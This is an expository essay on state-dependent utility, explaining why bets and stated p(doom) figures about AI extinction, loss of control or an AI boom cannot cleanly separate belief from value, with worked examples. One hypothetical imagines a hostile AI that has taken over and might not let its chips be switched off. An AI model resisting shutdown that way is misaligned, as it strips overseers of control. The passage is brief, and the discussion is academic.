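# State-dependent utility and whether probabilities of AI futures can be separated from values

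## How degrees of belief are read off choices

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. Much of it treats a person's choices, especially bets, as evidence of how likely that person thinks various events are. This method works only if the prizes are worth the same to the person whichever event occurs. When that condition fails, economists and philosophers call the person's utility state-dependent. A bet then reflects both belief and value, and the two cannot be separated from the bet alone. Human extinction, the loss of human control over AI and a future populated mainly by AI systems would all change what money, or nearly anything else, is worth to whoever receives it. People still assign probabilities to such futures, but it is unclear what those probabilities measure.

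The numbers became a public matter in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. People in the field call such a number a p(doom), which Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) defines as the chance that AI will lead to an extinction-level event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several more: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction.

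Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because no data and no agreed method support it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hinton making a similar point, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford adds that forecasters are usually tested by setting a deadline and waiting, which is not much use when the forecast is everyone's death. These complaints concern how well founded the numbers are, but a hunch can still be somebody's real degree of belief. The quoted figures may not even be real degrees of belief, since according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

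Other people distrust stated beliefs and look at conduct instead. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged those who worry about AI to make predictions one could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that the worriers' investment advice has mostly been bullish ("buy Nvidia"), because they also expect AI to become enormously capable, and that expectation outweighs their fears when they choose investments. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reports that the September warnings left most investors unmoved, but also that existential risk is hard to hedge, so their calm may reveal little about how likely they think it is. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that the writer Scott Alexander's stated chance of extinction by AI, between one in five and one in three, is higher than the chance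 of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a prediction market for the latter. Comparing a stated opinion with a market price in this way makes sense only if the two measure the same thing.

### States, acts and outcomes

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes between asking people what they believe and inferring it from their preferences. Economists favour inference, partly because it is meant to identify the beliefs on which people are ready to act. But inference requires a theory of how beliefs and preferences combine to produce a choice.

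In the standard theory, a state is a way the world might be that the chooser is uncertain about and cannot influence. An outcome is what the chooser ends up with, given an act and a state, and an act is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to release a powerful system now or spend two more years on safety work, and suppose (the figures are invented) that its credences and utilities are these:

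| | Aligning advanced AI turns out hard (credence 0.3) | Aligning advanced AI turns out easy (credence 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay two years | A modest system, under control, two years late (utility 80) | Full benefits, two years late (utility 90) |
| Release now | Loss of control (utility 0) | Full benefits at once (utility 100) |

The columns are states, the rows are acts and the cells are outcomes. The expected utility of an act *f* is the average of the utilities in its row, with the credences as weights:

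EU(*f*) = p(s₁)·u(*f*(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(*f*(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ)·u(*f*(sₙ))

Here *f*(s₁) is the outcome of *f* in state s₁, and so on. Delay scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87 and release scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the laboratory delays.

An observer who sees the laboratory delay can use the same calculation to infer a lower bound on its credence in "hard". With these utilities, the two acts tie when that credence is one ninth, so a laboratory that delays must have a credence of one ninth or more. If the observer thinks the laboratory minds losing control much less, and assigns that outcome a utility of 60 instead of 0, the tie moves to one third, and the same delay implies a credence of at least one third. The observer therefore has to know the laboratory's utilities already to infer its credence from this choice.

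The difficulty of alignment counts as a state because no decision by the laboratory alters it; research only changes how well prepared people are. Catastrophe belongs in a cell of the table, because the laboratory's choice can affect whether it happens. If the columns were instead "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", releasing now would look better in both, since the benefits come sooner either way. The formula gives each column a single probability whatever the act, so it would recommend release however likely catastrophe seemed. That reasoning is plainly wrong for a danger that delay might avert. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, remarks that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation assumes that acts can change the probability.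 Decision theorists call a chooser's influence over which state occurs moral hazard, and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, observes that they have traditionally been keen to assume it away.

So a p(doom) is usually a credence in an outcome that depends partly on what people choose, rather than a credence in a state. In the example, the chance of losing control is 0.3 if the laboratory releases now and zero if it delays. An outsider who shares the laboratory's credence about alignment, and thinks it equally likely to release or delay, would give a p(doom) of 0.15. Another outsider with the same credence about alignment, but certain that the laboratory will release now, would give 0.3.

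### From a bet to a credence

Betting offers a way to infer the laboratory's degrees of belief without knowing its values. An observer can attach the same small prize to any event of interest, and the bettor, as Baccelli puts it, tries only to benefit from the way the world goes and not to change it.

Let E be the event that aligning advanced AI turns out hard, and suppose that a referee will one day settle the matter. A ticket pays one dollar if E occurs and nothing otherwise. Somebody is willing to pay up to 30 cents for it and no more. At that price the buyer stands to gain 70 cents if E occurs and to lose 30 cents if it does not, and is indifferent between buying and declining. Writing c for the buyer's credence in E:

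c × 0.70 = (1 − c) × 0.30, so c = 0.30

The price of the ticket is the buyer's credence in E. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the buyer whether or not E occurs. The assumption seems harmless for most bets. The stakes are small, so a dollar gained matters about as much as a dollar lost, and an event like a football match does not change what the buyer can do with money.

The calculation changes without the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to the buyer in both worlds. If the buyer expects to have less use for money in a world where alignment is hard, so that a dollar there is worth half as much, the equation becomes c × 0.5 × 0.70 = (1 − c) × 0.30, and c is about 0.46. This buyer also pays 30 cents, so someone who saw only the purchase could not tell whether the buyer's credence was 0.46 or 0.30. A bet on extinction is an extreme case of this problem, because the winner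 cannot collect.

### What Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage wanted from choices

The ambition to measure belief through choice goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s wanted to measure beliefs and values together, starting from nothing but preferences. The procedure begins with what Ramsey called an ethically neutral event, one whose occurrence the person does not care about in itself. If the person is equally happy to have the better of two prizes ride on the event or against it, the credence in it must be one half. That event then serves to build a scale of utility: a sure prize that the person ranks level with a gamble on the event, best prize if it occurs and worst if not, lies exactly halfway between those two. Further gambles fill in the scale. Once it exists, any other credence follows from a single indifference. If someone is indifferent between prize A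 for certain and a gamble that gives B if E occurs and C if it does not, then:

credence in E = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

With utilities of 100 for B, 0 for C and 30 for A, the degree of belief is again 0.3. Baccelli objects that calling the event neutral assumes what the method should establish, since no pattern of choices shows that the prizes are worth the same whether or not the event occurs.

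The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed a simpler method. In 1937 he wrote that a person's degree of probability for an event shows in "the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet on that event", so there is no need to construct a separate scale of values first. The rules of probability then become rules for avoiding a sure loss. Someone who pays 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if E happens, and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, has spent $1.10 to receive exactly $1. The method only identifies the beliefs of bettors who are risk-neutral, for whom the second thousand dollars is worth as much as the first.

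Leonard Savage, an American statistician, removed that restriction in 1954. Savage set out a list of postulates about a person's preferences among acts and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a utility function that does not vary with the state and, given such a utility function, exactly one set of probabilities. Likelihood comes first and numbers later. Offer someone a prize x if E occurs, and the lesser prize y otherwise; then offer the same pair of prizes on another event, F. By the formula, the person prefers the bet on E exactly when

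p(E) × (u(x) − u(y)) > p(F) × (u(x) − u(y))

The difference in utility between x and y appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p(E) > p(F). This holds whether the bettor is cautious or reckless with money. Savage's postulates turn such comparisons into numbers by requiring that the states can be divided as finely as one likes, roughly as long runs of coin tosses would divide them. Comparing E with those small pieces determines its probability.

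The cancelling works only if the difference in utility between x and y is the same in E as in F. Two of Savage's postulates bear on this. The third says that the ranking of prizes does not vary with the state. Someone who prefers one prize to another outright must also prefer to receive it if a given event occurs, with everything else held fixed, for any event that makes some difference to their choices. Most people violate this with umbrellas and sun hats, because they would rather have the hat in general but the umbrella if it rains. The fourth says that the stakes do not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Someone who would rather bet on E than on F for a $100,000 prize must make the same choice when the prize is $1,000.

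A sensible person can violate the fourth postulate, even though both postulates sound like common sense and the fourth in particular sounds like a demand for consistency. Suppose someone thinks falling ill next year is exactly as likely as staying well. If ill, they would spend the first $1,000 on a nurse and have little use for more. If well, they would value each extra $1,000 about as much as the last. They could sensibly prefer to win a $1,000 prize if ill but a $100,000 prize if well. The fourth postulate forbids that pattern. An observer who inferred likelihoods from these bets would conclude from the first that the person thinks illness more likely, and from the second that they think health more likely, though their beliefs were the same throughout. Baccelli concludes, rightly it seems, that the postulate is a requirement of the measuring technique and not a condition of rationality.

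### When the same prize is worth different amounts

The ill person's utility for money is state-dependent, meaning that the same prize can have a different value, or add a different amount of value, in different states. Only a change in the amount added distorts a bet. If illness made life worse by a fixed amount, regardless of how much money the person had, the difference in value between winning and losing would stay the same, and the bets would still track belief even if the illness were dreadful.

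Buying insurance is an everyday choice that reflects both belief and value. Suppose a policy costs $500 and pays $10,000 if the holder falls ill. Someone for whom a dollar is always worth the same buys it only if their credence in illness is at least 0.05. Someone whose credence is 0.04 will also buy it, reasonably, if a dollar is worth about 1.3 times as much to them in sickness as in health. Insurance economists routinely assume that utility depends on health in this way. This causes them no particular difficulty, because an insurer mainly wants to know who will buy and can predict that without separating belief from value.

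The difficulty arises for someone who wants to know the belief itself. Baccelli imagines a foreigner who has a stake in predicting another country's election and tries to learn what a local expert believes by watching the expert's bets. The expert is convinced that a certain candidate will win, and thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no payoff collected afterwards would matter. The expert's bets therefore suggest that the candidate will lose, and the foreigner cannot tell from the bets alone that this is misleading.

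Savage's postulates rule out some cases of this sort, such as the person whose preferred bet changes with the stakes. But they allow a person for whom the utility differences between prizes are, for example, all twice as large in one state as in another. That person ranks the prizes the same way in every state and prefers the same bets at any stakes, but the factor of two doesn't cancel out when p(E) is compared with p(F). Choices that satisfy all of Savage's postulates therefore don't determine a unique probability.

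## Why choices do not fix a unique probability

### The same choices from different probabilities

Take someone whose choices fit the expected-utility formula with credences p and a utility function u that is the same in every state. Now pick any other set of probabilities q for those states, so long as q is above zero wherever p is. An observer can write the score of an act *f* in three equivalent ways:

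EU(*f*) = sum over all states s of p(s) · u(*f*(s))

= sum over all states s of q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(*f*(s))

= sum over all states s of q(s) · v(*f*(s), s), where v(x, s) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x)

The second line multiplies and divides each term by q(s). The third line moves the fraction into the utility function, so the new function v depends on the state. Every act therefore has the same score on the last line as on the first, so someone with credences q and utilities v will make the same choices as someone with credences p and utilities u, whatever acts are available.

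The laboratory in the earlier example had a credence of 0.3 that alignment is hard. An observer who prefers to credit it with 0.6 only has to multiply its utilities in the "hard" column by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and those in the "easy" column by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75:

| | Alignment hard | Alignment easy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, if the credence in "hard" is 0.3 | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | 0.7 × 90 = 63 | 87 |
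| Delay, if the credence in "hard" is 0.6 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.4 × 157.5 = 63 | 87 |
| Release, if the credence in "hard" is 0.3 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 70 |
| Release, if the credence in "hard" is 0.6 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 175 = 70 | 70 |

On the second reading, the laboratory thinks trouble is twice as likely but has half as much at stake if trouble comes. It delays on either reading, and no other choice among acts of this kind would show which reading is right. Its choices fix at most the products in the middle columns.

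Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, starts the same proof by assigning each state an arbitrary positive weight. Multiplying each state's probability by its weight, dividing the utilities in that state by the same weight, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one leaves the choices unchanged. Since the weights can be any positive numbers, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit those choices.

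Baccelli applies the result to an event that a person bets on as if it were a fair coin landing heads. For any two prizes, the person is indifferent between a bet that gives the first if the event occurs and the second if it does not, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. A credence of 1/2 in the event is the obvious explanation, but a credence of 1/3 also fits if the utility of every prize is 3/2 of its usual value when the event occurs and 3/4 when it does not. The person then thinks the event is half as likely to occur as not, but any prize is worth twice as much to them if it does, so the two outcomes carry equal weight in the bet (1/3 × 3/2 = 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2).

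Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that any group of people who satisfy Savage's postulates, however differently they behave, can be interpreted as sharing one set of probabilities and differing only in their utilities. So two people who bet heavily in opposite directions on whether alignment will prove hard might agree completely about the odds and differ only in whether they would have more use for the money if alignment proves hard or if it proves easy.

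Choices do not establish a credence of zero either. Savage calls an event null if the person does not care what any act pays should it occur, and his theory gives such an event probability zero. But a person who thought the event quite likely, and would find all prizes equally worthless if it happened, would choose in the same way. Baccelli shows that choices impose only two limits on an event's probability. It must be above zero if the person cares what acts pay in that event, and below one if the person does not. Someone who is indifferent to what a bet pays after human extinction could therefore have any credence in extinction short of certainty.

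### What Savage's postulates leave open

Savage's third and fourth postulates, on the ranking of prizes and on the size of the stakes, cannot exclude the second reading of the laboratory. They are conditions on how a person ranks acts, and both readings produce the same ranking, so if one satisfies the postulates, the other does too. Savage's theorem supplies a state-independent utility function that fits the choices, but it does not show that this function is the person's actual utility.

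Baccelli argues that stricter postulates would not fix a unique probability, since no condition on the ranking of acts can distinguish between the two readings. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues made the same point in 1995, when they called state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

### Ramsey's neutral event

Ramsey's method, with its ethically neutral event, seems better placed. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs the reasoning behind it. The test for a credence of one half is the swap from the coin example. The person prefers prize A to prize B but is indifferent between "A if E occurs, B if not" and "B if E occurs, A if not". Write c for the credence in E, and allow for the possibility that E affects what the prizes are worth. The indifference then means that

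c · u(A with E) + (1 − c) · u(B without E) = c · u(B with E) + (1 − c) · u(A without E)

and collecting the terms gives

c · [u(A with E) − u(B with E)] = (1 − c) · [u(A without E) − u(B without E)]

The credence c is one half only if the two brackets are equal. If A beats B by twice as much when E occurs as when it does not, c is 1/3, as in Baccelli's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* show that the derivation uses neutrality to write both "A with E" and "A without E" as plain A. This assumes that the value of A does not depend on whether E occurs, which is the point in doubt.

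An observer would find it hard to check that an event is neutral. Some of Ramsey's successors define a neutral event as one that passes the swap test, but an event with a credence of 1/3 can pass it. Ramsey himself required the person to be indifferent to whether the event occurs. They would have to be indifferent whatever prize they held, because the event's other gains and losses could balance out while money was still more useful in one of the two cases. To observe this, someone would have to offer them the event itself as an option. Ramsey imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty", who could offer whole courses of history. Elliott relays the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that anyone persuaded of such powers would no longer have the beliefs the experimenter had set out to measure.

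Elliott also thinks there are good reasons to suppose that no strictly neutral propositions exist, and tries to rebuild Ramsey's method without them. Strict neutrality may be too demanding a standard for everyday purposes, where a coin toss seems neutral enough. But to use the coin to measure a person's credence in, say, the loss of human control over AI, the observer must first place "a thousand dollars and humans have lost control" on the utility scale. That requires a gamble in which the coin decides whether humans lose control, and nobody can offer that gamble.

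### Dollars and yen

The second reading has looked artificial so far, with its utilities of 157.5 and 175. In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, with Seidenfeld, gave an example in which neither reading looks more natural. The example has three states, in which a dollar buys 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively. A trader is indifferent between three tickets, each paying one dollar in a different state and nothing in the other two. The sums are small enough that twice the money is worth twice as much to the trader.

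An American observer concludes that the trader thinks the three rates equally likely. A Japanese observer watches the same trader and records the winnings in yen. To this observer the tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen, and the trader is indifferent between them. Someone who is as happy with 100 yen in the first state as with 150 yen in the third must think the first state one and a half times as likely. Writing q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the trader's three credences:

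100 · q₁ = 125 · q₂ = 150 · q₃, and q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1

| Yen to the dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each ticket pays, in dollars | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What each ticket pays, in yen | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Credence if a dollar is worth the same in every state | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Credence if a yen is worth the same in every state | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

Each observer finds that the trader satisfies all of Savage's postulates. Each also finds a utility function that does not vary with the state, and exactly one set of probabilities that goes with it. The observers have used the same method on the same person, but they disagree about what the trader believes. The American can object that a yen is worth more to the trader in states where it buys more dollars, but the Japanese observer can also object that a dollar is worth more in states where it buys more yen. In Baccelli's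 version of the example, the probabilities vary with the unit of account, which is conventional.

The two observers differ by about seven percentage points at most, because the exchange rates are not far apart. The gap grows with the difference between the states. In an invented example, AI makes the world economy ten times larger in the "boom" state than in the "ordinary" state. Somebody is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1,000 in the boom state and one that pays $1,000 in the ordinary state, both adjusted for inflation. If a dollar is the constant prize, which is worth the same in every state and so serves as the unit for measuring belief, this person's credence in the boom is 1/2.

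If the constant prize is instead a share of world output, $1,000 in the boom is a tenth as large a prize as it is in the ordinary state. A person who accepts a tenth of the prize on the boom must think the boom ten times as likely, which gives it a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. Someone who puts equal money on an AI boom and on business as usual could therefore think the two equally likely, or could think the boom ten times as likely.

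Either unit can make sense. A person who would spend the winnings on food and medicine may get much the same good from $1,000 in either state. The share matters more to someone who wants a house by the sea or political influence, because in the boom they will be bidding against people who have ten times as much. An older argument also leads to 10/11. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of extra money is inversely proportional to how much one already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, rejected the proposal for extreme sums but thought nobody had suggested a better prototype for an ordinary person's utility. If the bettor's own wealth also grows tenfold in the boom, an extra $1,000 is worth about a tenth as much there on Bernoulli's rule, and an even bet again implies a credence of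 10/11.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage saw a version of the difficulty. *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) treats a person ideally as making a single lifetime decision about how to live. Real decisions concern what Savage called small worlds, which are simplified parts of that larger decision situation. In one example, Jones must decide whether to buy a sedan or a convertible, each costing a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The value of each option depends on uncertain events. The convertible is worth having only if a planned holiday somewhere warm goes ahead, either car would be a mistake if someone in the family is about to fall ill, and cash is a poor thing to hold if inflation is coming. The small-world analysis treats having the sedan, the convertible or the cash as a sure outcome, although each is really an act with uncertain results.

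Savage then asked when bets inside a small world yield the person's real probabilities. Suppose that the small world satisfies all the postulates, and that an observer works out the probability of an event B from bets with a better and a worse prize. Write P for the person's real probability and D for the difference in worth between the two prizes. What the observer gets is

Q(B) = P(B) × (expected D if B occurs) / (expected D overall)

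So Q equals P only if learning that B has occurred would leave the expected difference between the prizes unchanged. Savage called a small world a "microcosm" if the two agree, and a "pseudo-microcosm" if it satisfies the postulates but the two may differ. For example, suppose a point lands at random in a square, and the small world distinguishes landing places only by their distance from the left edge. If the prizes' worth is proportional to that distance, the probability inferred from bets is 3/4 for the right half of the square, although its real probability is 1/2.

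Savage was somewhat surprised to find that the utilities are correct in every pseudo-microcosm and only the probabilities can be wrong. Baccelli notes the same asymmetry in the general result. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number does not change the order of the prizes there, which differences between prizes are larger, or how cautious the person is about risk, and these are all that most decision theorists want from a measurement of utility. So an observer can learn a good deal from choices about what the person wants in each state where they care about the payments, but almost nothing about how likely the person thinks each state is. This is awkward because Savage's theory was supposed to give statisticians a foundation for probabilities.

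Savage thought the chance of being misled in practice was "remote", though he conceded that the lack of a usable test was "ground for caution". His confidence is understandable in cases like Jones and the cars, but harder to share for events like an AI boom or the loss of human control, which would change nearly everything that gives a prize its worth. Learning that such an event had occurred would almost certainly change the expected difference in value between two prizes, and the direction of the error may not be obvious.

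### Adopting the simplest reading by convention

Many economists would reply that all measurement involves some convention, and that we should adopt the reading with a state-independent utility because it is the simplest available. Ramsey offered a similar defence. According to Elliott, Ramsey held that measuring anything takes some "hypothesis or fiction", and that what is allowable in physics is also allowable in psychology.

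Karni agrees that the state-independent reading is a convention and counts that against it. The convention has no consequences for choice, so no choice could refute it. Even if a person has definite beliefs and chooses exactly as Savage's theory requires, nobody can test whether the probabilities the theory assigns are the person's beliefs. Karni also rejects the appeal to simplicity, writing that imposing substantive restrictions to attain mathematical elegance "is not good scholarship".

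The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Going from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so a table that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. But going from dollars to yen, or from dollars to shares of world output, changes the ratios between the inferred probabilities. The boom is as likely as the ordinary state in one unit and ten times as likely in the other. Choosing the simplest utility function doesn't settle which unit to use, because the trader's utility is equally simple in dollars and in yen. An observer has to decide what counts as the same prize before looking for the simplest utility function, and that decision settles the probabilities.

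When a person's attitude to risk differs between states, no state-independent reading exists, and the observer needs another convention. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, describe two. One sets the worth of an extra dollar, at the person's present wealth, to 1 in every state. The other gives the worst prize a utility of 0 and the best prize a utility of 1 in every state. Each convention yields a unique probability, but the two probabilities can differ. In their life insurance example, a person values money at face value while alive and by its square root if dead, and each state has an initial probability of 1/2. Suppose the prizes run from $0 to $100 and the person has $4. An extra dollar is then worth four times as much in life as in death, so the first convention gives life a probability of 0.8. Moving from the worst prize to the best is worth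 ten times as much in life, so the second gives 10/11. If the person's wealth rises to $25, the first convention also gives 10/11, even though death is no less likely than before.

The conventions are still useful. Under the first one, a cautious investor puts some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is positive, which is a convenient result for economists. Karni and Schmeidler add that the resulting probability need not represent what the investor believes. They also show that if two observers use different conventions, and so start from different probabilities, they will still predict the same choices after new information arrives, provided both update correctly. They will continue to disagree about the investor's beliefs.

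Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, do without a convention for separating probability from utility. Since only the products of the two affect choice, they write each product as a single number. Their theory still allows a person to revise their preferences in light of evidence, so it can serve many of the purposes for which people wanted probabilities. Their approach seems sensible for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't help someone find out how likely the person thinks an event is. The decision theorist Robert Nau, however, would say that probabilities free of all utility do not exist anyway.

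Getting people's probabilities and utilities wrong can make even predictions of their behaviour less reliable when they can influence which event occurs. Karni mentions an insurer who describes a customer's present choices correctly but has the customer's probabilities and utilities wrong. When new information calls for a new policy, the insurer may offer one that the customer is glad to buy but that no longer gives the customer a reason to take the precautions the insurer expects.

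One hypothetical official thinks an AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.3 and would count it as a loss of 100. Another puts the probability at 0.6 and the loss at 50. Both have an expected loss of 30, and they would buy the same insurance. But a safety measure that lowered the probability by 0.1 would be worth 10 to the first official and 5 to the second, so at a cost of 7 only the first would adopt it. An observer who treated the two as interchangeable, because the difference between them was conventional, would be wrong about whether one of them would adopt the measure.

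### When a natural constant prize exists

Some events leave little to argue about, because something is fairly clearly worth the same whether or not they occur. Savage's example is a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so a thousand dollars or a car is worth as much after one number as after another. The same is true of most sporting events for most people, and of the fine details of the weather in a distant city. Savage also shows that, if the postulates hold, the observer can measure belief with just one pair of prizes whose expected difference in worth does not depend on the event, even if other prizes change in worth.

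When an event affects prices, something other than money may serve as the prize whose value stays constant. Jones, who fears inflation, should bet in cars or groceries. If the currency trader does all their shopping in Osaka, at prices fixed in yen, the Japanese observer has the better claim to know what the trader believes. If the trader lives half the year in each country, it is unclear which observer is right. In each case the observer relies on facts about the person's life, not on further bets.

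Those facts include the person's other beliefs, because whether a prize keeps its worth depends on what the person expects the world to be like if the event occurs. An observer who does not know the person's beliefs will seldom know this. Savage acknowledged the difficulty when he said that the condition seems impossible to verify without taking the grand world "much too seriously". The observer's ignorance does not matter for a lottery draw, since nobody expects the world to differ depending on which number is drawn.

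Whether $1,000 would do as much good in an AI boom as without one depends on which goods become cheap, who owns the machines, and whether the bettor still has a job. People who agree on the probability of a boom may disagree on all of that. If humans lost control of AI, money and property might not survive as institutions, so choosing a prize with constant value would require guessing what the new order would permit. If humans went extinct, no prize collected afterwards would work, because a pair of prizes can measure belief in an event only if one is worth more to the bettor than the other when the event happens, and both are worth the same to a dead bettor.

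## Four ways the worth of a prize can depend on the outcome

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann described a harder case than the choice between a sedan and a convertible. A Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. The economist Jacques Drèze published the exchange in 1987.

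In Baccelli's fuller version of the story, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife wants his opinion of her chances and may use it to decide whether to have the operation. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes by offering him bets on the result. Mr Smith has a definite credence and chooses by expected utility, but his life would change completely if she died.

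Baccelli stipulates Mr Smith's credences and utilities, then checks whether an observer who sees only his bets could recover the credences. The prizes run from $0 to $100. If Mrs Smith lives, a prize of x dollars is always worth x to her husband. If she dies, its worth depends on how he takes her death, and Baccelli considers four reactions:

| Mr Smith's reaction to her death | Worth of $x if she dies | His credence that she will die | Value to him of a free ticket that pays $100 if she lives | Value to him of a free ticket that pays $100 if she dies |
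|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | 50 | 5 |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | 50 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 |

Each ticket's value is his credence that it will pay, multiplied by what winning would add. For the cautious husband, the ticket on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5.

### Caution and asceticism

Without his wife's support, the cautious Mr Smith would abandon his ambitious projects and take fewer risks. We can represent this by valuing a prize at the square root of its dollar amount if she dies, so that the first $25 adds as much as the next $75, and at its full dollar amount if she lives. His choice between bets can then depend on the size of the prize. Suppose a spinner has five equal sections, one of them red. He can bet that his wife will die, which he thinks has a probability of 1/2, or that she will live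 and the spinner will land on red, which he thinks has a probability of 1/10. For a $9 prize, the first bet is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to him and the second is worth 1/10 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on her death. For a $100 prize, the bets are worth 5 and 10, so he chooses the second.

The switch violates Savage's fourth postulate, which requires that the stakes not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. An observer therefore cannot use these bets to rank the two events by likelihood, let alone assign them probabilities. Savage's method works for a bettor with any attitude to risk, provided that the attitude is the same in every state.

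A transformed economy could have this effect. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1/2 to AI taking over most paid work. With a salary, they can absorb a loss, and they value winnings at face value. Without one, they would live on their savings and be much more cautious. If prizes are in thousands of dollars and the person has Mr Smith's two utility functions, a $250 prize is worth 0.25 in the ordinary economy and 0.5 in the transformed one, so they would rather win it in the transformed one. A $4,000 prize is worth 4 in the ordinary economy and 2 in the transformed one, so they would rather win it in the ordinary one. Their small bets would suggest that they think the transformation more likely than not, and their large bets that they think it less likely. An observer who tried both sizes of bet would at least notice the inconsistency.

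The ascetic Mr Smith would give up worldly concerns for prayer and meditation if his wife died. Money would then be a burden to him, so x dollars would be worth −x. In this version, his credence that she will die is 1/3. Before the operation he still prefers more money to less, because a sure $100 is worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 100, or about 33. But he would rather not receive the money if she dies. This violates the third postulate, under which someone who prefers $100 to nothing outright must also prefer $100 to nothing if a given event occurs.

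He would refuse a free ticket that pays $100 if she dies, so he values it below a ticket on an impossible event, which is worth nothing to him. If his bets showed what he thinks likely, he would have to think her death less likely than an impossible event. An observer who rescaled the values of his bets to sum to one, to read them as probabilities, would get 2 for her survival and −1 for her death.

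However, he prefers the same bet whatever the stakes, whether $9 or $100, because the difference in worth between two prizes is the same size if she lives as if she dies, and only its direction changes. Baccelli appears to have been the first to point out in print that a person can violate the third postulate while satisfying the fourth. Decision theorists had tended to treat the fourth as a stricter version of the third, perhaps because economists have little interest in people who want less money.

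Some prizes are worth having in one outcome and worse than nothing in another, which is rarely true of money. Suppose the prize is a thousand advanced chips, installed and running. If humans are in control, the owner can rent the chips out at a profit. If a hostile AI has taken over, the chips add to its power, and the owner would rather they did not exist. Someone holding a ticket that delivers the chips if there is a takeover would therefore pay to get rid of it. We can infer from the payment that they think a takeover is possible, but not how likely they think it is. The prize would never be worse than nothing if the owner could always switch the chips off, but an AI that had taken control might not allow that.

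### Null events

The devastated Mr Smith would not care about anything if his wife died, so every prize would then have the same worth. However low that worth is, it enters the score of every bet equally, so it doesn't affect which bet he prefers. He would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if she dies. He would pay up to a full dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if she lives, because he minds losing the dollar only if she lives, and then he gets it back. He therefore bets as if he were certain that she will survive, although his credence is 1/2.

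This time he satisfies all of Savage's postulates. His wife's death is a null event in Savage's sense, because he does not care what any bet pays if she dies. Baccelli distinguishes events that are cognitively null, because the chooser gives them probability zero, from events that are conatively null, because no prize makes a difference to the chooser if they happen ("conative" means having to do with wanting). An event can be null for both reasons. Savage in effect treats every null event as cognitively null, but the two kinds produce the same choices.

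Human extinction is the natural AI counterpart. One person thinks it impossible that AI will kill everyone. Another thinks it more likely than not and has no interest in any payment that would fall due afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that both divide the future into an AI boom, an ordinary economy and extinction, and that a dollar is worth the same to them in the first two:

| | AI boom | Ordinary economy | Extinction |
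|---|---|---|---|
| First person's credence | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second person's credence | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Most that either would pay for a ticket worth $1 in this case | $0.75 | $0.25 | $0 |

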